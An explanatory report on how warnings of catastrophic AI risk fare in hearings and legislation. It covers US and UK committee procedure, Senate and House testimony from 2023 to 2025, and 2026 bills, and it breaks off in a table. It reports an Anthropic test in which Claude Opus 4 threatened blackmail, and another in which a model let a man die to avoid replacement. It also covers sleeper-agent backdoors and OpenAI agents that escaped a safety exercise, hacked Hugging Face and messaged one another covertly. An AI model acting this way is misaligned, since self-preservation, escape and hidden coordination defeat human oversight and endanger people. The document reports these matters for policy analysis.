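# How catastrophic AI risk claims fare in legislative hearings and policy

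## How a legislative hearing works and what counts as policy uptake

Catastrophic AI risk claims are statements that advanced artificial intelligence could kill very large numbers of people, do damage on a similar scale, or escape human control. Since 2023, scientists, heads of AI companies and former laboratory staff have made such claims to lawmakers in public hearings and private meetings. Several legislatures have since passed laws that mention catastrophic risk. It is harder to determine whether the warnings had much to do with those laws, which requires knowing who gets to speak at a hearing and what steps a bill still faces afterward.

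### Inside a US hearing

A hearing is a formal committee session in which invited witnesses give evidence and answer lawmakers' questions on the record. In the US Congress, the committee's chair, who always comes from the majority party, has the main say over whether to hold one. Committees receive far more bills than they could study in detail, according to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's guide *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The chair picks the ones that get formal attention.

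Planning for a hearing starts with a memorandum to the chair. According to a checklist for Senate staff from the Congressional Research Service (2009), the memorandum usually covers the need for the hearing, possible witnesses, political considerations, and the expected outcome, which can be legislation, a committee publication or "hearing only". So staff often have an outcome in mind before they invite witnesses.

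Nobody testifies without an invitation. Staff look for candidates and often interview them first. Committees generally try to hear a range of views. But they may also invite people of one view only, and they sometimes include a celebrity to attract the press, according to the guide to arranging witnesses in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A committee can compel a reluctant witness with a subpoena, a binding legal order, but it seldom needs to because most people are glad of the chance to publicise their opinions.

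The minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings if a majority of its committee members ask the chair before the hearing ends. It rarely uses this right formally. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) describes the right as a "backstop" that usually leads the two sides' staff to bargain in advance and the majority to invite someone the minority wants. The chair sets the date and place of any extra day and decides whether the minority's witnesses appear individually or as a panel. The extra day generally has to keep to the subject of the original hearing.

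Witnesses submit written testimony before the hearing, in the Senate at least a day ahead and often two or three. Committees seldom limit its length. The House also has a disclosure rule for witnesses from outside government, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). They must list related federal grants and contracts and foreign government payments from the past 36 months. They must also state whether they serve as a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the subject, as every company head and many researchers at an AI hearing do.

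Each witness first gives a short oral summary, by custom about five minutes long. Most committees ask for an oath only when they are investigating something. Members then ask questions, which staff have often drafted, and the parties usually alternate. House rules give each member five minutes per witness, and several Senate committees have adopted a similar limit. If twenty members each take a single five-minute turn with a panel of four, the questioning lasts 100 minutes. Each witness then gets about 25 minutes, including the time members spend asking questions, which is little time to explain how a machine might come to resist its operators.

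Few members may attend a hearing. House committees need two members present to take testimony, and most Senate committees need only one, according to the guide to witness testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). A scientist may warn of human extinction to only one or two members, and the transcript will still include the full testimony. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording online within 21 business days. The printed version can also include answers to written follow-up questions and letters from people who never appeared.

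### What still has to happen to a bill

A hearing ends without a vote on any bill, and a bill can go forward in Congress even if the committee never held a hearing on it or its subject.

A bill normally needs a markup, the session in which committee members amend the text and decide by majority vote whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees seldom hold a markup unless they expect to approve the bill. Approved bills go on a calendar, and many stay there until they lapse at the end of the two-year Congress.

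In the House, the majority's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor. Most of these bills go through a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. Other bills usually need a simple majority, under terms that the leadership's allies on the Rules Committee write.

Bills are harder to pass in the Senate. Passage takes a simple majority there too, but senators can block most bills by refusing to let debate end, known as a filibuster, and ending one usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009, but Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster?*, notes that they will still need Republican votes for most legislation. Even if an AI safety witness persuades every senator in one party, a bill may therefore still fail.

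Both chambers must then agree on identical text, and the president has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Congress rarely achieves.

Few bills become law. On November 3, 2026, the president signed H.R. 8205, which renewed an act on treatments for the nerve disease ALS, as the 138th public law of the current Congress (Congressional Record, GovInfo, 2026). Clerks number House bills in the order members introduce them, so members had introduced more than 8,000 by then. That is fewer than two laws for every hundred House bills, and including Senate bills would lower the ratio further. The ratio somewhat understates success, because leaders fold small bills into large ones.

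### British committees and private briefings

The members of a British select committee are backbenchers, people without a government post, from across the parties. The Institute for Government's *Election of select committee chairs and members in the House of Commons* explains that MPs have elected most Commons committee chairs by secret ballot since 2010. An inquiry usually opens with a public call for written evidence, so a researcher can submit a warning without an invitation, though the committee still chooses whom to hear in person.

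The committee produces a report, which its members try to agree unanimously. According to the Institute for Government's *Select committees*, the government has committed to answering every such report within 60 days, though it often takes longer. This makes influence easier to trace than in Washington, because anyone can compare the committee's recommendations with the government's reply. The committees are fairly weak, however. Ministers have to respond to recommendations but don't have to adopt them, and a committee has little means of punishing a witness who ignores a summons.

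Much persuasion happens outside both settings. A briefing is an informal, usually private meeting in which experts or advocates inform a lawmaker or staff. Nobody performs for the cameras, and an aide can ask a basic question without embarrassment, but outsiders learn almost nothing. For a closed Armed Services Committee briefing on Yemen, Congress's *Daily Digest* (2025) lists the subject and the names and posts of five officials, but not what they told the members. A meeting between an AI researcher and a senator's aide usually leaves no public record.

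### What the witnesses are claiming

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass deaths or very large damage. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress limited existential risk to extinction and defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Many philosophers would consider a permanent worldwide tyranny run by machines an existential catastrophe, but under the act it would be only a global catastrophe.

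Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Experts disagree about where it begins. A study listed in *All Governances Papers* by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, found that some definitions cover failures of present-day systems while others apply only to far more advanced ones. It proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), prepared with guidance from more than 100 experts, sets a demanding standard. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, at least one system must be operating beyond anyone's control, and regaining control must be expensive or worse. Two witnesses at a hearing may therefore use the phrase for events as different as a coding assistant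 misbehaving and the end of human government.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. P(doom), a half-joking term, is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and two people who both answer "10 percent" may have different outcomes and time frames in mind.

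Testimony tends to combine three separate claims: that a danger exists, that it has a certain likelihood, and that a particular law would reduce it. A lawmaker can accept that AI might escape human control but vote no because the chance seems tiny. Another who puts the chance at one in five may also vote no, believing that the proposed licensing bill would only protect the largest companies. A laboratory test in which a model evades its overseers helps show whether the danger exists, but it is little help in estimating the likelihood and almost none in judging whether a licensing agency would reduce it.

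The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. The 2022 act is one way to legislate despite that dilemma, because lawmakers could vote for it without agreeing on how likely any threat was. In it, Congress listed threats of "varying likelihood", including asteroid impacts, pandemics and accidents with emerging technologies, and ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk.

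### The ladder of policy uptake

Policy uptake is how far a claim progresses from getting lawmakers' attention towards being written into law and enforced. Separating these stages is useful because people who report influencing policy often don't say which one they mean.

1. Attention. A committee invites the witness, members turn up, somebody asks a serious follow-up question. Translational Science Benefits, a Washington University guide for researchers who want to document their impact, treats expert testimony as "evidence of potential influence" on policy. "Potential" is the word to hold on to.
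2. Public statement. A lawmaker repeats the claim in a speech, letter or interview. This costs little, although opponents can quote it later.
3. Bill introduced. A single member can do this alone, and the count of House bills shows how freely members do.
4. Committee vote. The chair has now spent scarce time on the idea, and a majority of those voting has backed it.
5. Enactment. The bill has survived both chambers and the president.
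6. Enforcement. Officials write the rules, collect the reports, and penalise those who don't comply. Laws can stall here. The 2022 act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security until December 2023 to send Congress a report on catastrophic risk. The assessment that Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND prepared under the act came out only in 2024, and that was a duty to write a document, with no company fighting it.

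Claims do not always move through the stages of uptake in order. Congress passed the 2022 act as part of the annual defence authorisation, a huge bill that includes many smaller ones, and a president can act by executive order without a bill. A claim may also change along the way. If witnesses warn of extinction and Congress responds with a duty to report cyberattacks, that counts as some policy uptake, but hardly as uptake of the extinction claim.

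### When a law follows a testimony

A law that matches a witness's testimony may have other causes. Suppose that in February the chair of a Senate committee has a draft bill requiring developers to test whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The chair invites a biologist to testify because her views fit the bill, and in March she tells the committee that the models could give such help. In June the police arrest a man who used a chatbot to plan a poisoning. Over the summer two AI companies that already run such tests lobby to impose them on cheaper rivals. In October a senator who has been blocking the bill finds herself in a close election and drops her objection. Congress passes the bill in December, and the biologist's institute celebrates the law in its annual report.

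The law would quite possibly have passed without her testimony, since the chair could have found another biologist. Her testimony may still have mattered, perhaps by winning over one wavering member or by giving the staff a better definition. Knowing that the law passed after she testified is not enough to tell whether her testimony made a difference.

Mclaren, in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, summarises a study by the political scientists Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, who compiled records of 74,082 hearings and 755,450 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Committees were more likely to call analytical experts, such as agency officials and researchers, when they had no bill before them. Partisan incentives mattered more once there was a bill. Because of this timing, expert warnings would tend to come before legislation even if lawmakers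 learned nothing from them, so counting the laws that follow testimony can overstate its influence.

Elections also make it harder to credit a law to a hearing. The Senate testimony of September 2026 came weeks before midterm elections in which Democrats won the chamber. They will take over the committee chairs in January, and every bill that has not passed will lapse. If an AI law follows in 2027, the change of chairs will explain it at least as well as the hearing does.

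It is also possible to underestimate a hearing's influence. The Institute for Government, writing about British committees, warns that long-term influence can matter as much as short-term influence and is harder to measure. A member who first hears about loss of control over AI in one Congress may act on it two Congresses later and have forgotten who raised it.

Some evidence that testimony influenced a bill is stronger than timing alone. Distinctive wording from written testimony sometimes appears in a bill, and dated drafts can show what staff changed after the witness spoke. Staff can also say what persuaded them, although they have reasons to flatter the experts they work with. The cleanest test compares lawmakers who received the information with similar lawmakers who did not, which researchers can do by assigning briefings at random. They cannot do this with a Senate hearing, because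 the committee picks the witness and members decide whether to attend.

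## What witnesses told lawmakers about AI catastrophe, 2023 to mid-2026

Hearing transcripts show what lawmakers heard and what they asked next, though not who persuaded whom. Between 2023 and 2025, some members of Congress went from asking about AI disasters in general to asking about specific experiments in which an AI model had threatened someone. Over the same period, the leading AI companies became less willing to ask for binding rules.

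### An extinction warning and an answer about jobs

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising the AI industry. Altman's opening statement mentioned serious risks but not extinction. The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, raised the subject by reading aloud an old line of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, called job losses his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

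Altman talked about jobs, saying that GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature", that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that better jobs would follow. Montgomery also talked about jobs and IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus then said that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Given a second turn, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him, and the next senator, Josh Hawley of Missouri, asked about elections.

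Blumenthal misread a plain sentence of Altman's, but Altman had two chances to explain it and did not mention extinction either time. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) used Altman's vaguer phrase in its headline.

The clearest exchange about catastrophe that day began when Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, half-joking, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed an agency that would license any model above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety tests, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and audits by outside experts. Marcus asked for a safety review before release, like the one for new drugs, a monitoring agency with the power to recall products, and money for safety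 research. Kennedy then asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules and whether he made a lot of money.

Other senators asked about the details of a law. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina compared AI to nuclear power plants, which need a licence, and Altman agreed at once that AI tools should need one too. Montgomery resisted the idea of a new agency. Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked what a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power behind a model, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents.

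Senators spent most of the session on subjects other than catastrophe. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked who would own a song in the style of Garth Brooks, and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota described a fake polling place that ChatGPT had invented. Many senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. That comparison gave them a reason to regulate AI even if they had no view on human extinction.

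### July 2023: bioweapons, rogue AI and the next election

Ten weeks later the subcommittee invited three witnesses who were much more willing to talk about catastrophe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains sworn testimony from Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who pioneered much of modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist.

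Amodei spent most of his five minutes on biology. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months on whether AI could help people make biological weapons. He said that some of the necessary steps require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that the models of 2023 could fill in a few of those steps, unreliably. Based on the trend, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them in two to three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply of advanced chips, require tests before models are released, and fund research on how to test them.

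This claim was stronger than Altman's because it was based on a measurement and gave a date. Its weak point was the extrapolation. A model that supplies some missing steps this year may not supply the hardest ones in three years, and the senators could not judge from a short statement whether it would.

Bengio warned about losing control of superhuman AI. He thought human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. He asked for licences, for as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable, and for secure laboratories under several governments to study defences against "rogue" AI. He told Blumenthal that good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100. He called this his own calculation but did not explain it, and Blumenthal moved on to Russell.

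Russell testified about how people could keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would take control, and Russell compared the world's response to answering an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office reply. Blumenthal repeated the comparison a few minutes later. Russell's proposals included a kill switch that must operate if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself, and compulsory recall of systems that break the rules. He argued that a company facing recall would have a strong reason to find out how its own systems work.

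Blumenthal had read the testimony and mentioned human extinction in his opening remarks. He then listed job losses alongside it as potentially one of "the worst nightmares", and his first question was about the 2024 election. Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Klobuchar asked about fake campaign videos, and Blackburn asked about privacy and country music. No senator asked about biological weapons or loss of control in the first round.

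In the second round, Blumenthal returned to the warnings. He described an AI that might, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water, and asked whether defences were possible. He also asked about compulsory shutdown mechanisms, a duty to report dangerous incidents, and minimum qualifications for people who test models. Hawley asked about Taiwan's chip factories and about Kenyan contractors who screened ChatGPT's training material for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. The chip questions, which led to the subject of China, followed from the first recommendation of Amodei, a witness who was himself worried about catastrophe.

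The chair's publicity afterwards was more mixed. The press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, led with his warning about what AI will do if nobody controls it, but the first heading below that was "Election Security".

### Dissenters, insiders and industry's share of the witnesses

None of the three July witnesses doubted that the danger was real. In December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed-door forum on "doomsday scenarios" for his colleagues. There, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, disagreed with the doomsday framing. Participants' written statements are public, but there is no transcript to show which side the senators found more convincing.

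The Judiciary subcommittee's last AI hearing of that Congress, on September 17, 2024, featured witnesses with inside experience of the industry. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI; and David Evan Harris, an adviser to a Californian technology and democracy project. Saunders warned that highly capable AI could carry out cyberattacks by itself or help create new biological weapons. He wanted to make it easier for employees to bring such concerns to the government.

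Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six of the subcommittee's AI hearings from 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then marked passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, and grouped them into recurring themes. Three stood out: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies that build it are serving American values. Industry witnesses voiced these ideas and senators repeated them, often without the original caveats. Leach doesn't count how often each theme came up, so the study can't show how much of the testimony each one took up.

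Leach also argues that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, and gives a figure of ten out of sixteen. The paper's own list has 21 names, and the result depends on how one counts them:

- Eight of the 21, or 38 percent, have only a technology industry label.
- Marcus and Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academic and industry, bring the number to ten.
- Three more with some past or present industry tie, including Toner and Saunders, bring it to 13, or 62 percent.

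Industry experience was common among the witnesses, but they did not share one message. The widest count of witnesses with that experience includes Saunders, who left OpenAI and then testified about its dangers, as well as Altman.

The study covers catastrophic risk most fully under the theme of inevitability. In July 2023 Blumenthal said superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. In the same hearing he dismissed the idea of pausing development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach is right that these statements are hard to reconcile, and notes that Bengio and Russell had both signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause. Neither raised it in his opening statement.

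Leach exaggerates, though, in saying that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider rules that would slow the technology or limit the companies' power. Altman had asked for an agency that could take away a company's licence, and Blumenthal had proposed a licensing system. The paper also quotes Russell's estimate that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion as an example of hype about benefits, but Russell's next words were about Turing's warning that machines would take control.

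Leach says that AI models copy and predict rather than learn or understand, and that they will never live up to the industry's promises. That view has become hard to defend, because AI systems have since produced original research. It also limits the study. Leach does not ask whether Amodei's forecast about biology was sound, and someone who regards powerful AI as a marketing story has little reason to.

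### From licences to the race with China

In May 2025 Altman testified again, to the Senate Commerce Committee, at a hearing about winning the AI race. Two years earlier he had asked for an agency to license the most powerful models. When Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked him about requiring government approval before AI is released, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

By then Republicans controlled both chambers, and the mood had changed. At a House hearing on May 21, 2025, Republican members attacked the European Union's AI Act and stressed the need to stay ahead of China (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*). Altman's new message would have suited them much better than his old one. None of the four witnesses came from a frontier AI company.

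Anthropic also shifted, though by less. In 2023, Amodei told the Senate that new models should have to pass rigorous tests before public release. In June 2025, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Anthropic's co-founder and policy head, Jack Clark, whether some high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark thought it was "too early". According to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he wanted industry and government to agree on the tests, ideally within a year, before considering whether voluntary testing was enough.

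Clark had a point about the order of work, and Amodei had also said in 2023 that the science of testing was in its infancy. But Clark also told the committee that he expected extremely powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. On his timetable, the tests would be ready in mid-2026, leaving Congress roughly half a year to decide whether to require them and to pass a law. The first section's account of how bills move suggests that this was unlikely.

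He still called for a federal framework with transparency rules, and said that states should keep the option to act if Congress did not. So Anthropic had stepped back from one important demand, while OpenAI's chief had reversed his position on licensing. Either company may have been protecting its business or adjusting to a Republican Congress, and Anthropic may also have learned that good tests were harder to design than it had hoped. Testimony alone cannot show which of these explanations apply.

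### Catastrophe inside a hearing about China

Khanna's exchange with Clark took place on June 25, 2025, before a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Although the hearing was subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", two of the three witnesses argued that AI might escape everyone's control.

Mark Beall, of an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, said the United States was in one race with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence. He described the second as "humanity against time", since people might lose control of such a system no matter who built it. He asked for a classified government programme to measure the risk of losing control, and for narrow talks with Beijing about limits if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

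Clark described an experiment on Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most advanced model. Researchers made it an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if it was replaced. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly when tested, but that nobody had yet seen this outside such extreme tests. He then said that Americans could manage the problem at home but not in China, and recommended tighter controls on chip exports.

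The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, worried more that the United States would hold itself back by dwelling on everything that could go wrong. He and Beall disagreed partly about which mistake would be worse. Delay is dangerous if China can take the lead and use it to dominate others, but winning the race does not help if nobody can control the winning system.

Members combined the themes. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, raised several in one opening statement. He described a therapy chatbot that responded approvingly to a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents, showed a video of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and played a scene from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a machine army. He also promised a bill to make human-level AI safe. Ritchie Torres of New York used the race to superintelligence to defend tax credits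 for clean energy. Shontel Brown of Ohio asked about workers. Khanna heard that mandatory checks were premature, then turned to unemployment among young graduates.

Jobs and children's safety came up in both 2023 and 2025, but China's role changed more. In the May 2023 hearing, senators mentioned China mainly as a complication. Graham said that no international arrangement would work if it left China out. By June 2025, China was the reason for holding the hearing, and even the witnesses most worried about loss of control presented their proposals as ways to win the competition with it.

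### Did the questions become more specific?

Four of the fourteen members who asked questions in June 2025 asked about AI that resists or escapes human control. Krishnamoorthi brought up a test in which a model could save itself from replacement by letting a man named Kyle die. Clark at first spoke of "extreme circumstances", but when pressed he agreed that the model had chosen to save itself.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. This was weak reassurance because a company can publish evidence of a fault without knowing how to fix it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said researchers had built such "sleeper agents", which act normally until a certain word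 or phrase sets them off. He added that one of his teams would need about a month to check a single model for them, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better".

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked what "red line" the United States could not allow the Chinese to cross in developing AI that conducts its own research and writes its own programming. Beall put it at the point where a system could build its own successors, and Moran agreed completely. Although Moran had asked about China, Beall's answer would apply just as much to a laboratory in San Francisco.

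Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked the hearing's most direct question about loss of control. She wanted to know whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, and whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Nobody answered at the hearing because her time had run out, so she asked for written answers.

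These questions named experiments and mechanisms, whereas Kennedy had spoken of a "berserk wing" two years earlier. One likely reason is that AI companies had published results that members could ask about. The comparison is limited because the 2025 questions came from a different chamber and committee, and because Blumenthal had already asked about self-copying AI and compulsory shutdown in July 2023.

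Lawmakers' questions about remedies shifted away from mandatory safety rules between 2023 and 2025. In 2023, senators asked who should hold a licence, where the legal threshold should lie and who was qualified to test a model. In June 2025, only Khanna asked about mandatory checks, and most of the detailed policy questions concerned chips, electricity and whether Congress should block state laws. No member asked for an estimate of how likely a loss of control was. Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota, who had just said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, asked how "substantial" a risk was, but he meant the risk that safety work would slow America down.

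By April 2026 some of the discussion had moved outside formal hearings, to a House roundtable and a panel organised by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. A senator in the minority can hold such a panel without a committee chair's agreement and can choose every speaker, so Sanders's panel is better evidence of what he wanted people to hear than of growing attention in Congress as a whole.

### What happened outside the hearing room

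The transcripts contain signs of earlier meetings that left no public record of their own. In May 2023 Blumenthal thanked Altman and Montgomery for meeting senators privately. In July, just before his question about qualified testers, he referred to a conversation with Amodei about Anthropic's biological testing. In 2025 Krishnamoorthi knew that Clark had fed his diary to Claude after the birth of his child, because Clark had told members so at an earlier meeting. Dunn greeted Clark with "good to see you again".

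A member's sharp question may therefore come from something they learned weeks earlier, possibly from the same witness who then answers it in public. In that case, the persuasion happened before the hearing. Conversely, a senator who talks only about elections on camera may have spent an hour discussing bioweapons with an aide the day before. Transcripts also don't show how silent members reacted or what they did about it later.

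Even a lawmaker's own account of what influenced a bill needs checking. In July 2023 Blumenthal said that panellists at two earlier hearings had told the subcommittee that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, should not protect AI. He said that he and Hawley had introduced a bill to that effect "based on that feedback". This is the clearest claim in these hearings that testimony led to legislation, though it concerned liability rather than catastrophe. But Hendrix shows that Blumenthal had called Section 230 a past mistake in his opening statement in May, before Altman and the other panellists testified.

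## What Congress did after the warnings of summer and autumn 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and at the end of that month a former OpenAI employee gave similar warnings to a Senate subcommittee. By early December lawmakers had written much tougher AI safety bills than they had before the attack, but Congress had not passed any of them. Most of these events have exact dates, so readers can check which bills came before which warnings.

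### Bills from before the attack and just after it

Some of the proposals predated the attack. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) had introduced S. 2938, a bill to create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) and Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts) had a broader draft ready, which would preempt (override) state laws on the same matter for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

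Two House bills made the news on July 23, after the attack. One would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, and Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, tied it directly to the "unprecedented" cyber incident. The description fits the bill that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, were promoting in September. The other, the FRONTIER Act from Obernolte and Trahan, would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most capable models. Its sponsors took it from a larger package, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), so the attack may have affected its timing more than its content.

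House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One would require developers of advanced AI to follow transparency rules, report incidents and undergo outside audits. This appears to be the FRONTIER Act. If so, that bill reached a committee vote, the fourth stage of policy uptake, before any of September's warnings.

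### A resignation and an estimate of over 10 percent

On September 3 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, as cosponsor. He also called for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes him as the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He mentioned the Hugging Face attack in his announcement and argued that companies that admit they are losing control of a technology should not be free to make it more advanced.

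Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned the following week and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team working on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, then publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

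People who followed the field already knew these odds, but most people had never heard them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of AI, had estimated 10 to 20 percent, and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had spoken in 2025 of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". It also mattered that Hubinger still worked for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

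Lawmakers reacted within days. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that the resignation had jolted them and that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week. Five days later, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported several new bipartisan efforts. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. Lieu was publicly promoting the kill-switch bill and privately urging Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House.

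Another result was the Innovators Caucus, a group for small AI businesses that Representatives Russell Fry of South Carolina and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia were founding. Its aims included starting work on a federal framework for regulating AI and giving small companies a say in it. The two members had responded within a week to a public argument about human extinction. The argument had some effect on policy, in that it got their attention, but their response mostly left out the extinction claim.

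Hawley and Blumenthal's letter gives better evidence of what persuaded its writers. They sent it after the insiders spoke but gave the attack as their reason. They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed doubts about whether such agents could damage the country's computer systems. The passages Solender quotes mention neither Coxon nor anyone's estimate of the odds of extinction. Lawmakers don't always give their real reasons, and an attack on computer systems is easier to raise in a letter to party leaders than the end of humanity. Still, the letter suggests that the insiders made the subject urgent and that the attack gave senators a reason they were willing to put in writing.

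Sanders also arranged a private, bipartisan, one-hour briefing for senators on September 16. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, lists three speakers: Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face breach. No AI company was on the programme. Cotra could tell senators what the agents had done, which is a different kind of evidence from Hinton's or Tegmark's expectations about future systems. The briefing counts only as attention on the ladder of uptake.

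News about the attack was still coming out at the time. Stan reports that in the week of Coxon's post, six research groups said OpenAI's agents had used at least ten other undisclosed websites to pass messages to one another. A senator who became more worried that week could have been reacting to Coxon, to Hubinger or to this news.

### What the September bills would have done

By mid-September, members of Congress were circulating at least six AI safety proposals. The table follows the accounts by Solender, Axios and three others. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes most of the bills. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' report on the talks between Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) covers the bill from Senator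 John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had asked witnesses in 2023 about a "berserk wing" of the AI community.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duty | Preemption | Furthest stage by the end of September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | The Energy Department tests advanced AI and assesses the risk of incidents, including loss of control | None reported | Bill introduced |
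| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Large developers publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk" | Three years, for state laws on AI development | Bill introduced, possibly a committee vote |
| House kill-switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Powerful models must have a kill switch, and the Department of Homeland Security can order shutdowns | None reported | Bill introduced |
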